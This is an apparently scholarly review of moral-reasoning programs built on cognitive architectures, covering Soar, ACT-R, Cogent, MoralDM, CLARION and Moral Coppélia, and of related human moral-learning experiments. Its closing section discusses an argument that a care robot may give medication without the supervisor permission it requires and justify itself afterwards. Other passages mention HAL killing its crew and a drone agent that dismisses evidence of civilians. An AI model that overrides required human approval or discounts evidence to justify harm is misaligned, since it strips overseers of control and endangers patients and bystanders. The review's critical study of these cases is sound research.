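*Application of soar cognitive agent based on utilitarian ethics theory* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2017) describes a home robot that uses Soar and receives food requests from members of a simulated family. *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (Hajdas, 2025), a review of nine programs, reports that the robot can obey, partly obey or disobey. Partial obedience might mean suggesting a different food. The robot receives the users' health data with each run, gives each action a utility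 score and selects the action with the highest score. CareBot did not have the option of partial obedience when its diabetic patient asked for a sugary dessert.

Suppose a diabetic father asks the robot for cake. In this invented example, cake scores 8 for his enjoyment and −6 for his health, fruit scores 4 and 0, and a flat refusal scores −2 and 0. If the robot adds the two scores, it suggests fruit, which beats cake by 4 to 2. If health counts for half as much, cake wins by 5 to 4. The programmer therefore has to decide the moral question of how far the father's health should outweigh his wishes.

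Hajdas reports that a run counted as successful if the robot ranked its actions and chose the one with the highest utility. This criterion tests only the robot's arithmetic, so if the designers had accidentally reversed the health scores, the robot would have encouraged diabetics to eat cake and still passed.

When Soar can't settle a choice, it sets up a smaller problem about that choice and returns the result to the original problem, as *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* explains. But if the utility scores always favor either obeying or refusing, Soar never needs to do this, and a short conventional program could make the same choice.

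The group also ran Soar on a humanoid robot using ROS, a common set of software for controlling robots. *Implementation of a Refusable Human-Robot Interaction Task with Humanoid Robot*, by Dang, Tran and colleagues, describes how the robot can refuse an inappropriate spoken command, such as "go", depending on the symbol its image recognition detects. The work is valuable because it uses Soar to connect perception, language and action in one working agent. But the robot is a hybrid only in the engineer's sense, because recognising a symbol is not a moral reaction.

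### Leaving the yellow key alone

In *There Is No Agency Without Attention* (2017), Paul Bello and Will Bridewell, who designed ARCADIA, object that AI researchers have come to treat agency as acting to maximise reward, whereas lawyers and many other scholars connect it with personal accountability. They propose a spectrum of control that leads towards agents people could hold responsible.

In a later program, they used ARCADIA to model self-control. Hajdas describes an agent in a simple grid world that is carrying a green key back to its base and comes across a yellow one. By stipulation, delivering the green key is good and picking up the yellow one is immoral. The agent succeeds if it leaves the yellow key and delivers the green one.

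The program is relevant to artificial moral agents even though yellow keys have no moral significance. Bello and Bridewell regard self-control as a foundation for utilitarianism, deontology (an ethics of duties) and virtue ethics. This is plausible, since an agent that abandons its decisions at the first distraction can't reliably follow any of them. The program also addresses a gap in LIDA's deliberation, which has no counterpart to William James's effort to keep a difficult idea in mind.

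ARCADIA contributes an account of intentional action, one of the main things its designers built it to explain. But they hard-coded the conflict between picking up the yellow key and delivering the green one, so the agent doesn't work out that the two are incompatible. They leave a bigger role for the architecture's attentional priorities and a more robust representation of desires to future work. The rudimentary representation of desires is a serious gap in a model of temptation. Someone who dislikes cake doesn't need self-control to decline it, and an agent with only a rudimentary desire for the yellow key has little to resist. A more convincing program would increase the agent's desire for the key in steps and show when it gives in.

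### Two agents and a drone strike

*Cogent* (2018), a master's thesis at Auburn University, presents a platform for writing agents in a specialised programming language. The platform is more a toolkit than a fixed design for a mind. It represents a decision as a network of connected items and looks for the combination of items that fits together best. Its agents can use this method to explain, deliberate, deduce and draw analogies.

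Hajdas describes a case in which an uncrewed aircraft could make a lethal strike with a large expected benefit, but might kill civilians. The programmers wrote a utilitarian agent and a deontological one. Both run on Cogent, so the difference between them comes from the networks the programmers specified. Cogent is therefore useful for comparing ethical theories, but the programmer still has to choose the theory. The developers suggest that a future agent might reason about which ethical model to use.

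Unlike a list of scores, such a network includes links between items. Under a standard definition of coherence, the agent accepts or rejects each item. A positive link is satisfied if the agent treats both items the same way, and a negative link is satisfied if it accepts one and rejects the other. Each link has a weight, and the best combination of acceptances and rejections is the one with the highest total weight of satisfied links. Cogent searches for a good combination by spreading activation through the network.

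As an example with invented weights, suppose the agent accepts that a strike would stop an attack, and a positive link of weight 5 connects this benefit to the strike. A negative link of weight 8 connects the strike to the belief that civilians are in the building. A positive link of weight 3 connects that belief to its evidence, a sensor report.

| Decision | Belief that civilians are present | Satisfied links | Total |
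|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | Accepted | Benefit (5), report (3) | 8 |
| Strike | Rejected | Benefit (5), civilians (8) | 13 |
| Hold fire | Accepted | Civilians (8), report (3) | 11 |
| Hold fire | Rejected | None | 0 |

The agent strikes, although the link protecting civilians has the greatest weight. It satisfies that link by rejecting the belief that civilians are present. People do something similar when they doubt a report because it conflicts with what they want to do. A programmer could prevent this by making the agent settle its beliefs about the target before it considers the strike. If the agent has already accepted that civilians are present, holding fire wins by 11 to 8.

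Whether a Cogent agent would make this mistake depends on how its programmer connects beliefs to actions. An engineer would have a good chance of spotting the problem because Cogent can display the network. According to Hajdas, this display was also the main way to check the drone agents, whose developers acknowledged that they had not tested them properly.

### A trolley model built one test at a time

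Madl and Franklin only proposed writing ethical tests before the code. In *Ethical Test Driven Development*, Highstead, West and colleagues (2020) apply this method to a small ACT-R model and show what changes at each step.

Kent Beck set out the general method, test-driven development, in a 2003 book. Each new test should fail at first, because the code to pass it doesn't exist yet. The programmer then writes code until the test passes, and tidies the code before adding another test. Highstead and colleagues compare this with Karl Popper's idea of falsification, in which a test can refute a theory.

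Highstead and colleagues divide the work of building an artificial moral agent between philosophers and programmers. The philosophers start from an "ideal observer", an imagined judge who is logically consistent and has all the relevant facts, and turn the judge's verdicts into specific tests. A component called the Oracle stores these tests. The programmers see only the tests, but they can ask the philosophers to clarify them. The philosophers also examine the results for harm that no test covered. Highstead and colleagues prefer this to a process in which philosophers finish a theory and hand it to engineers, because abstract principles do not specify how a machine should apply them.

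Their model contains a tram that can't stop and an agent that controls a switch. Position *a* sends the tram down the main track, and position *b* sends it onto a spur. The agent began with no code, so the tram killed a person on the main track. The programmers then made the agent always choose *b*. This saved the person on the main track, but in the next test the tram killed someone on the spur.

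Two if-then rules solved that problem. If someone was on the main track, the agent chose *b*, and if someone was on the spur, it chose *a*. The last test was the classic dilemma, with five people on the main track and one on the spur. Both rules applied, and they conflicted. The programmers changed the code again so that the agent operated the switch if there were fewer people on the other line. The agent then chose *b*, and one person died instead of five.

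When two rules both apply, ACT-R usually chooses the one with the higher utility, a number it can adjust through experience. This number measures how well a rule has worked for the agent, not utility in the moral sense. Highstead and colleagues do not report using these utilities to settle the dilemma. They describe the solution as a count, which a programmer could write in almost any language.

### What the tram's tests leave open

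The table compares the successive versions of the agent. The last row adds a rule the programmers did not use, and the last column adds a case they do not describe. The switch starts in position *a*.

| Agent's code | One person, on main track | One person, on spur | Five on main track, one on spur | One on main track, five on spur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dies | Lives | Five die | One dies |
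| Always choose *b* | Lives | Dies | One dies | Five die |
| Two if-then rules | Lives | Lives | Rules conflict | Rules conflict |
| Count people | Lives | Lives | One dies | One dies |
| Choose *b* if anyone is on main track, otherwise *a* | Lives | Lives | One dies | Five die |

The crude instruction to always choose *b* passes the classic trolley test. It fails only because the method also requires programmers to rerun the test with one person on the spur. This requirement is a strength because it stops programmers from solving the newest problem by reintroducing an old one.

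The rule in the last row passes all three of the tests that Highstead and colleagues describe, but it doesn't count people. It protects whoever is on the main track, even if that means killing five people on the spur. A test with the numbers reversed would distinguish it from a rule that does count, but other cases would remain untested. For example, the counting agent leaves the switch alone when there is one person on each track. That may be the right answer, but it results from how the programmers worded the rule, and no test required it.

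A passed test therefore shows only that this version of the code gives the required answer in this situation, not which principle the agent follows. Highstead and colleagues call the version with two if-then rules essentially deontological and the final version utilitarian, but the two behave identically whenever only one person is in danger. This also weakens their hope of explaining an agent's action by tracing it back through the code and the tests to a principle of the ideal observer. Such a trace might correctly show where a rule came from, but the same tests could have come from a different principle.

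Highstead and colleagues acknowledge a larger problem with the footbridge version of the dilemma. An agent that minimises deaths would push a man in front of the tram to save the five, whereas people tend to resist doing so. They say that adding this case would break their model and require new tests and a different set of ethical values.

Changing the values would not be enough. The agent has information only about how many people are in each place, and in those terms the footbridge case is the same as the switch case, since five people die if the agent does nothing and one dies if it acts. No rule that uses only those numbers can permit the switch and forbid the push. The agent would also have to represent how the man dies, for instance whether his death is a means of saving the others or a side effect. Philosophers disagree about which of these features matters. A programmer could make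 the agent pass the test by forbidding it to push anyone, but it might still drop the man through a trapdoor.

Highstead and colleagues conclude that a human-like agent needs a model of how people choose between moral systems. They also mention HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to answer questions accurately and to conceal the purpose of the mission. HAL kills the crew to avoid lying to them. It could have passed a test of each order separately, because the danger arose only when both applied. For the same reason, an Oracle would need tests of how rules interact, and the number of combinations grows quickly as rules are added.

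### A thousand rescues

A recent program that uses no named cognitive architecture shows how much more a broader evaluation can reveal. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes five agents with the same planner, which breaks a task into smaller tasks and finally into single actions. Each agent had orders to rescue a particular victim from a grid with dangerous areas, and could come across other victims on the way.

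The amoral agent followed its orders. The utilitarian agent made detours for other victims if its utility formula favoured doing so, and the deontic agent avoided dangerous areas but made no detours. A fourth agent combined the utilitarian formula with the ban on dangerous areas. The dutiful agent did the same, but made a detour only if it could still reach its assigned victim in time. The programmers wrote all the values and constraints by hand, as in the architecture programs, but they ran each agent on the same 1,000 random scenarios.

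When dangerous areas also slowed the agents down, the deontic agent, which obeyed the rule against danger, completed 81.3% of its assigned rescues and the amoral agent completed 72.6%. When Muñoz-Avila and colleagues removed the delay, the amoral agent completed every assigned rescue and the deontic agent still completed only about 81%. Obeying the rule had seemed to help only because of how the simulation treated time, which a single successful demonstration would not have shown.

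In the same experiment, performance depended heavily on how an agent combined rules with utilities. With no delay, the fourth agent completed 50.7% of its assigned rescues and the dutiful agent 81.1%, though neither entered a dangerous area. The dutiful agent also saved more people overall, an average of 1.54 per scenario compared with 1.36 for the fourth agent.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues attribute the difference in assigned rescues to keeping commitments, but the utility formula may also have contributed. The formula awards 50 points for picking someone up, usually far more than it deducts for a short detour, and it leaves out anything that happens after the pickup, including the assigned victim's death if the detour causes it. The dutiful agent's extra check covers later events, so it may have helped partly by correcting a short-sighted calculation of consequences.

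This evaluation does not require a planner. The food robot could have been tested in the same way, by varying the family's health and preferences and comparing the robot with one that always obeyed.

### Are any of these programs hybrids?

None of these programs has been shown to combine learned moral reactions with explicit rules. The food robot uses hand-written utilities, and the rule about the yellow key is part of the ARCADIA program. Programmers specify the items and constraints in Cogent's networks, though the way activation passes between items may look like intuition. The ACT-R agent changed its behaviour between tests only because people rewrote its code. ICARUS handles a moral choice with explicit concepts, goals and skills, and Iba and Langley's conclusion does not depend on a learned intuition competing with them.

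Moral learning is uncommon in this field. Of the nine programs Hajdas reviewed, only one adapted its moral framework over time, and it was a neural model of stealing food, not one of the agents discussed here.

These architectures could support the missing learning component. Soar could compile a deliberation about a norm into a quick rule, and ACT-R could learn from other people's reactions which of two rules to prefer. Outside these architectures, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes an agent that learns its behaviour from rewards and uses a separate reasoning unit to infer its moral obligations. Further components are meant to guarantee that it complies. The design combines learning with explicit moral reasons, but the reasons override learned behaviour when the two conflict.

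CLARION is closer to the original hybrid proposal. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* describes its explicit rules and learned action tendencies as proposing behaviour together, with either able to guide the other.

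## Models compared with human moral judgments

CLARION is also one of the few architectures whose moral models researchers have tested against people's answers. An older program, MoralDM, had a similar test in 2008. It does not run on a named cognitive architecture, but it closely resembles a hybrid agent because it combines explicit rules with a memory of earlier decisions.

### Rules and remembered cases

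Psychologists have found that people often refuse to trade certain values, such as human life, for anything else. They call these protected or sacred values. Someone who holds one tends to care more about the act itself than about its consequences, and often prefers doing nothing to violating the value.

MoralDM models people's tendency not to intervene, even when intervening would save more lives. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) illustrate this tendency with a famine scenario in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*. A convoy is taking food to a refugee camp. Redirecting it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants in the original study tended to let the convoy continue to the first camp.

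The program reaches a decision in four steps:

1. **Translation.** A language program turns a simplified English version of the dilemma into formal statements. These include statements that "you" could give an order, that the order would save one group of people, and that it would cause another group to die. The program infers that "you" have a choice between giving the order and doing nothing.
2. **Comparison of outcomes.** MoralDM adds up the consequences of each choice, using a store of 1.2 million everyday facts to tell good outcomes from bad. The order scores 900 and inaction scores −900. A number called *k*, between 0 and 1, determines how different two scores must be before the program treats them as different. A protected value raises *k*, which makes the program less sensitive to numbers.
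3. **Rules.** If no protected value is at stake, MoralDM chooses the higher score. If one is at stake and the scores count as close, it chooses the option that does not violate the value. If the scores are far apart, it chooses the higher score despite the protected value.
4. **Remembered cases.** At the same time, MoralDM compares the dilemma with every case it has already solved. It looks for similar structure, such as matching causal links, and adopts the choice that most of the similar cases support.

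For the famine, *k* rises from 0 to 1, the program treats the two scores as close, and it follows its rules by leaving the convoy alone. It can reach the same answer from an earlier case about road safety, in which moving some funds would have saved 200 lives in one area but caused 50 deaths in another. If the rules and the cases disagree, the program follows the rules, so earlier cases can decide the answer only when the rules don't provide one.

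The psychological claim depends mostly on the value of *k*, and the published formulas for it do not match the example. In the famine case, the formula for raising *k* gives an increase of 0, not 1. The scores also differ by 1,800, while the test for closeness allows at most 900 even when *k* is 1. A program that followed the formulas as printed would send the convoy to the second camp.

### How often MoralDM agreed with people

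Dehghani and colleagues first ran MoralDM on eight dilemmas from two psychology studies, and counted a choice as correct if it matched the participants' choice in the original study. MoralDM got all eight right. With only its memory of earlier cases, it would have failed on three, because it had no case to use for the first dilemma and none with a similar structure for two others.

They then tested MoralDM on all 12 dilemmas from a study by the psychologists Ritov and Baron. It got 11 right, as did the remembered cases alone, while the rules alone got eight. The rules failed on a dilemma about Israeli settlements, for instance, because the program had no information that land could be a protected value. MoralDM found the answer by analogy with other cases, such as one about a nature preserve.

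These scores are less impressive than they look. Participants chose the option with the lower score in all eight of the first dilemmas, so a program that always did the same would also have got eight out of eight. Blass and Forbus (2015) note in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* that doing nothing is always the right answer in the rest of the group's collection. If that includes Ritov and Baron's dilemmas, a program that never acted would have scored 12, one more than MoralDM.

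Dehghani and colleagues used automatic translation partly to reduce what they call tailorability, the freedom to describe a dilemma in whatever way makes the program succeed. The precaution was sensible, but the language program could not handle eight of the 12 dilemmas, so the researchers encoded those by hand.

In a third experiment, they tested the memory with 254 different sets of solved cases. It gave more correct answers as the sets grew, mainly because it left fewer dilemmas unanswered. The share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but the change was not statistically significant.

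### Finding the right precedent

A person has too many memories to compare each one with a new dilemma. People also tend to recall cases that look similar on the surface, which can be the wrong ones. Blass and Forbus describe a bomb that is about to kill nine guests in a restaurant. In one version, you can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest. In the other, you can throw a guest onto the bomb. Participants generally accepted throwing the bomb and rejected throwing the guest. One explanation is the principle of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but forbids it as a means. Someone who remembers one of these cases is likely to recall it when faced with the other and copy the wrong answer.

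Blass and Forbus made two changes to MoralDM's memory. A fast, rough comparison now selects up to three promising cases, and only those go through the detailed comparison of structure. The program also merges similar cases into generalisations. Each fact in a generalisation has a probability equal to the share of merged cases that contain it, and the program ignores facts with a low probability. For example, if it merged four dilemmas in which the harm was a side effect, and only one involved a bomb, "side effect" would have a probability of one and "bomb" a probability of one quarter.

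They tested the new version on eight dilemmas that formed four easily confused pairs, like the bomb cases. For each dilemma, they trained the program on every combination of the other seven. Searching the generalisations worked exactly as well as comparing the dilemma with every case in memory, the method whose performance they had treated as the best achievable. Every method improved with more training cases. The correlation between the number of training cases and success was 0.40 with generalisations and 0.32 with separate cases.

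This is an advance in retrieval, since it gets the same accuracy from a search that could work with a much larger memory. It shows less about moral learning. A final check rejected any answer that contradicted the known facts, so the program could fail to answer but could not give a wrong answer. Hand-written rules had also worked out in advance whether each choice violated a protected value, how many people it affected and whether the harm was a means or a side effect. The training cases included the correct choice and a justification in those terms. The program therefore had to find the relevant precedent using distinctions that people had already chosen for it. Blass and Forbus leave learning those distinctions to future work.

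### Emotion against reasoning, or motives behind both

MoralDM gives a verdict but does not model how long a person would take to reach it or how sure they would be. Bretz and Sun's *Two Models of Moral Judgment* (2018) used CLARION to compare two theories on a broader range of human data. Hajdas reports that Bretz and Sun compared their models' permissibility ratings and response times with people's. The rated actions included pushing someone onto the tracks and pressing a button to drop someone onto them.

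One model follows the dual-process view, in which emotion and reasoning compete. It reproduced some of the pattern in human judgments but did not match the data for impersonal dilemmas, in which the agent causes harm from a distance.

One possible reason lies in the theory itself, which attributes people's reluctance to the emotion that close, physical harm arouses. When someone only has to pull a switch, little emotion opposes the calculation, so the model relies mainly on the number of lives. It should therefore treat impersonal dilemmas with the same numbers almost identically. Human answers vary more. For example, Christensen and Gomila found that people hesitate over cases on which they disagree, whether or not the harm is personal.

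Bretz and Sun's other model is based on motives. One part of CLARION represents what an agent wants, and these wants influence both the agent's implicit reactions and its explicit reasoning. Someone with a strong desire to protect others might feel an urge to save the five people and also reason that saving them is right. Someone who cares more about not doing wrong might recoil from pushing the man and also recall a rule against it. In both cases, feeling and reasoning agree, which the dual-process model does not predict. The motive-based model captured all the main features of the human data, including the results that had originally supported the dual-process view.

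For designers of hybrid agents, this is the most relevant result in the group. It suggests that fast and slow processes need not correspond to two different kinds of moral verdict. But the motivational theory came out of CLARION, which Sun developed, and the same two researchers built the model of the rival theory. A supporter of the dual-process view might have built a stronger model of it. Motives also give a modeller more to adjust, which alone can let a model fit more data.

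Two further models that Hajdas reviewed were compared with people more loosely. In eBICA, an architecture that adds emotions to a general model of the mind, simulated agents can hit, yield to, greet or ignore one another. "Moral schemas" define what is normal between them and make an agent more likely to correct a departure from it. The designers compared groups made up only of virtual agents with groups that also included people. They concluded that eBICA can reproduce human-like behaviour, such as maintaining a social hierarchy. Few people would call that behaviour moral, and the designers gave no figures for how well eBICA reproduced it.

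MONE, the neural model that learns not to steal food, is based on the brain regions involved in moral emotion. Its designers counted how often the agent ate an apple that belonged to someone else, over three sets of runs that added factors such as hunger. They concluded that moral behaviour depends on an intact amygdala, and also on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when drives and norms must be combined. This is consistent with studies of the human brain, but many models could be consistent with a finding this general.

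### Experts and offenders

Moral Coppélia is a program from Amsterdam whose designers compared it with two very different groups of people. An early version imitated experts in medical ethics. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, gave it three weighted duties: respecting a patient's autonomy (1), avoiding harm (0.74) and doing good (0.52). For each action, the program multiplies each duty's weight by how far the action serves that duty, on a scale from −1 to 1, and adds the results.

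The program agreed with the experts on all six cases that Pontier and Hoorn tried. In one, a man refuses safe surgery for a large growth on his face because he has resigned himself to being an outcast. Trying again to persuade him counts −0.5 for autonomy, 0 for avoiding harm and 1 for doing good:

(−0.5 × 1) + (0 × 0.74) + (1 × 0.52) = 0.02

Accepting his refusal scores −0.02, so the program recommends trying again, as the experts did. If the weight for doing good had been 0.49 instead of 0.52, the program would have recommended accepting it. In another case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again scored higher under the weights, but the experts favoured accepting his decision, so Pontier and Hoorn added a rule that gives two extra points to any action that fully respects autonomy. The program has three weights and a special rule,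 so its ability to match six yes-or-no answers is not very surprising.

A later version faced a harder test. Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, added emotion and personality to the program. It now scores an action by

satisfaction = (*w*₁ × morality) + (*w*₂ × expected benefit) + (*w*₃ × expected emotional state)

In one study, 153 participants reported how likely they would be to make a criminal choice in four scenarios. They also rated how risky the choice seemed and how bad they would feel about it, and completed a personality test that measured honesty and humility. In the model, a person's score for honesty and humility determined the weight of morality, *w*₁.

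Pontier and colleagues adjusted the other settings to fit the answers of half the participants, then used those settings to predict the answers of the other half. They describe the prediction error as relatively low. The full model predicted better than versions that used morality, benefit or emotion alone.

This is better evidence than a fit to all the data at once, because the model had to predict answers that were not used to set its weights. The new answers came from new people but covered the same four scenarios, so the test does not show that the weights would work for a different crime. The competing models were cut-down versions of Moral Coppélia, so the result is stronger evidence for including all three factors than for this way of combining them. Participants also reported what they thought they would do, and people may be wrong about that or unwilling to admit it.

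### Learning when to follow a rule

In all of these models, someone decides in advance how much a rule should count. MoralDM's rules always override its remembered cases, and Moral Coppélia uses preset weights. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) proposes that people learn how much a rule should count from experience. When a decision turns out well, they rely more on the strategy that produced it, whether following a moral rule or weighing costs and benefits.

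A common formula in reinforcement learning expresses the idea. Each strategy has a value *Q*, and after each decision the value of the strategy used changes:

new *Q* = old *Q* + α(*R* − old *Q*)

*R* is how good or bad the person judges the decision to have been, and α, between 0 and 1, is how fast they learn. The higher a strategy's value, the more likely the person is to use it next time. Suppose both strategies start at 0, α is 0.3, and following a rule leads to an outcome the person judges as −1. The value of following rules falls to −0.3, and after a second such outcome to −0.51. With a typical formula for turning values into choices, the chance of weighing costs and benefits next time might rise from 50% to 65% and then to 73%. Maier and colleagues also built a version that estimates how often each strategy leads to good outcomes, instead of giving it a single value.

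Four experiments tested the theory on 2,328 participants. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas and saw the outcome of each decision before making the next. For half of them, weighing costs and benefits always led to a good outcome and following the rule to a bad one. For the other half, the outcomes were reversed. Following the rule sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting, so participants could not do well by always acting or never acting.

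In the first experiment, the share of people choosing the option that weighing favoured rose from 51.8% on the first dilemma to 68.2% on the last in the group where weighing led to good outcomes, and fell from 55.7% to 44.3% in the group where following rules did.

Participants might have learned that weighing works, or only that acting works better than doing nothing. Maier and colleagues fitted models of both kinds of learning to each participant's choices in the last three experiments. The table gives the estimated percentage of participants whose choices each kind of model explained best. The few remaining participants showed no learning.

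| What paid off | What participants learned about | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Strategies | 89.4 | 92.5 | 85.5 |
| Weighing | Acting or not acting | 5.2 | 5.0 | 11.1 |
| Following rules | Strategies | 27.9 | 35.8 | 41.9 |
| Following rules | Acting or not acting | 67.3 | 60.8 | 53.5 |

The theory works well for people who learn to weigh consequences, but it describes only a minority of those who learn that following rules leads to good outcomes. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because weighing consequences is one strategy, whereas there are many rules. Someone who learns to trust the rule "tell the truth" gets little help from it in a dilemma about killing. If so, an agent would need a separate estimate for each rule and would learn more slowly.

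The learning also affected other decisions. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between two medical charities. One promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research, and the other supports conventional research. Participants who had seen weighing lead to good outcomes gave the first charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 for the others. In the third experiment, Maier and colleagues found no significant effect on donations across all participants, but they did find one among those who had learned about strategies. In the fourth, participants who had learned about strategies still showed the effect about two hours later, in what they believed was an unrelated study by other researchers.

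This mechanism would be a natural addition to a hybrid agent. *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*, a 2023 workshop paper on the same research, suggests using it to make AI decisions safer. An obvious risk is that an agent that told several white lies with good results might come to rely less on rules in general, including the rule against killing. People in the experiments generalised in much this way. After 13 dilemmas in which weighing consequences led to good results, they agreed more strongly that it can be right to harm some people for the sake of others.

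Outcomes in the experiments were also unusually informative, because one strategy always worked and participants saw the result immediately. Outside the experiments, a lie may harm someone years later without the liar ever hearing about it.

### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Maier and colleagues' results suggested that people mostly learn by estimating how often each strategy works, but they had not designed their experiments to settle this. In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (2025), Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues tried to do so by having 130 participants each make 125 decisions about a runaway railway wagon. Participants could send it towards a reservoir, where it might release a pathogen into a city's water, or down a closed track, where it might kill a colleague. Following rules favoured the reservoir, while weighing the likely deaths favoured the closed track.

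In 30% of trials, a computer error sent the wagon the other way. Suppose you choose the closed track, the wagon goes to the reservoir by mistake, and nobody gets hurt. If you repeat a choice because success followed it, you will choose the closed track again, but if you think about how the success came about, you will be more inclined to choose the reservoir.

The participants used some of both kinds of learning. When the computer had obeyed them, they repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. When it had not, the figures were 88.6% and 88.7%. In a model that mixed the two kinds of learning, thinking about causes had an average weight of 45%. The differences are small, and Tahmasebi and colleagues concede that participants may have learned about a particular track, or even a particular key on the keyboard, instead of a moral strategy. They planned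 to vary the dilemmas to find out.

UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Lieder, describes evidence that attention determines which outcomes people learn from. People who attend to how their actions affected distant others learn to give them more consideration, while people who attend mainly to their own group become more tribal. Guided reflection on the most important consequences of a past decision reduces this bias. These findings fit LIDA's principle that an agent learns only from what reaches its attention.

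People can also learn from correction instead of consequences. In two experiments in *moral decision making on the fly*, participants learned new moral rules from corrective feedback on their decisions. An agent could learn from a teacher in the same way, but it would depend on the teacher to decide which answers were correct, just as the participants depended on the experimenters.

### Attention that moves between a goal and a rule

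Maier and colleagues' participants used one strategy or the other for each decision. People might also go back and forth between a goal and a rule while making a single decision. *Making Human-Like Moral Decisions* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) presents an agent that does this, using decision field theory, a psychological model. The agent must cross a grid to reach a destination. Constraints forbid certain moves and discourage it from entering certain squares, just as a driver should not go the wrong way down a street or drive on a sidewalk.

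Before each move, the agent deliberates in many steps. At each step, it considers either the goal or the constraints, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. Every possible move gains or loses support according to how it compares with the alternatives on that consideration. Support accumulates across steps but fades slightly at each one, and similar moves reduce each other's support. When deliberation ends, the agent makes the move with the most support.

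This can give a different result from taking a weighted average. Suppose that three moves have these scores:

| Move | Score for the goal | Score for the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Compromise | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fast | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The compromise has an average of 1/3 whatever the weights are. The averages of the other two moves always add up to 2/3, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more, and the compromise can never have a higher average than both. But people often prefer a compromise, and decision field theory can reproduce that preference.

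Loreggia and colleagues recruited 185 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They turned each of the 81 squares in the grid into a question about which road to take at a junction, and about 21 people answered each question. The researchers combined the answers into 200 simulated human journeys and compared these with the agent's, using a measure of difference that is 0 when two sets of journeys have the same pattern. The agent came closest, at 0.262, when it attended to the constraints 80% of the time. It was closer to the human journeys than an agent that took a weighted average, with any of the weights the researchers tested.

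Since the agent beat the alternative at every setting, its advantage does not depend on a particular choice of weights. But each simulated journey combines the answers of many people, none of whom made a whole journey, and someone who had broken a rule at one junction might have been more careful at the next. Respondents also saw two numbers for each road, one for speed and one for safety, which the researchers had calculated from the agent's scores, so the study shows how people trade one number against another after someone else has identified and measured the moral consideration.

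### Human-like and good

A model's match with human answers is evidence about psychology, and the strength of that evidence depends on which other models would also have matched. For example, a program that never acts is a serious rival to MoralDM. The same data can support a model more strongly if researchers fix its settings using some dilemmas and then use it to predict answers to dilemmas of a different kind. They could also use the model to predict which people will disagree with each other. Matching the majority answer, as MoralDM does, discards information about these disagreements.

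Even a perfect match with human judgments would not show that a model's answers are right. Maier and colleagues mention the play *Terror*, in which a fighter pilot shoots down a hijacked airliner with 164 people on board to save 70,000 in a stadium. About 36% of people who saw the play found him guilty. A model that matched the majority would acquit him every time, but its verdict would give the 36% no reason to change their minds.

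The majority view can also change. In Maier and colleagues' first experiment, two groups of similar people began with nearly the same preferences, but after 13 stories one group favoured weighing consequences and the other favoured following rules. A designer who wanted an agent to decide as people do would have to choose which group to copy, and the data don't show which to choose. Values also differ between cultures. Dehghani and colleagues cite evidence that different cultures protect different values, and they designed MoralDM so that researchers could change its values to match. This is useful in a model of human judgment, but in a robot it would make the right answer depend on which country's settings the owner had installed.

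Researchers in this field disagree about whether machines should copy people at all. Blass and Forbus argue that machines should learn and reason about morality as we do if we are to trust them with high-stakes decisions. In their paper's supplementary material, they add that criminals and psychopaths should not be able to teach their machines to serve them at other people's expense. This exception is reasonable, but applying it requires a standard for judging people's norms that does not come from copying people.

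Pontier and Hoorn want machines to behave better than most people do, so they object to copying average behaviour, which includes misbehaviour. The later version of Moral Coppélia illustrates the problem. It predicted people's behaviour best when it included the feelings and temptations that lead them to break the law, so a robot that used those settings to choose its own actions would sometimes break the law too.

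Such a model could still be useful to a robot that had other standards for its own conduct. Loreggia and colleagues hope that machines will one day warn people who are about to make an unethical choice. To warn a tired driver against running a red light, for example, a machine would have to predict how the driver will weigh the light against being late, and it would also need a separate standard for judging that the driver should stop.

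## Tests on a robot and with users of a conversational agent

Most of the moral programs built on cognitive architectures ran only in simulation, but two came closer to ordinary use. One ran on DIARC, a robot architecture, and used sensor readings from a real building to decide whether a robot could take a photograph. The other ran on ACT-R and talked with 63 people about COVID-19.

### The painkiller and the missing supervisor

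DIARC (Distributed, Integrated, Affect, Reflection, Cognition) comes from the roboticist Matthias Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University. Scheutz and the psychologist Bertram Malle argued in 2014 that robots in homes and hospitals need moral competence. In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, they imagine a robot caring for a man who can barely move. He wakes in severe pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot has a duty to keep his pain low, but it must also get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any medication. The drug would not harm him, but the connection is down, so the robot can't reach the supervisor.

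In deontic logic, with O for "it is obligatory that", the robot's rules imply both

O(give the drug) and O(not give the drug)

The robot can't do both, so the rules don't determine what it should do. Scheutz and Malle suggest resolving this conflict with Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". Since the robot can't reach the supervisor, it has no duty to get permission. They conclude that it can then also drop the ban on giving medication without permission, and justify itself to the supervisor afterwards.

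The last step doesn't follow. The robot can't get permission, but it can refrain from giving the drug, so the ban still applies under Kant's principle. The robot needs some other reason to put the man's pain first, such as how severe it is and how certain the robot can be that the drug is safe.

Their broader argument is more convincing. Whenever both doing something and not doing it would harm someone, an order either way can create a dilemma. Such cases are common in care work. For instance, a patient may miss a dose of medicine unless someone interrupts her sleep. Designers can't list all these cases in advance, so a robot needs some way to reason about them. This doesn't show that the reasoning has to resemble a person's.

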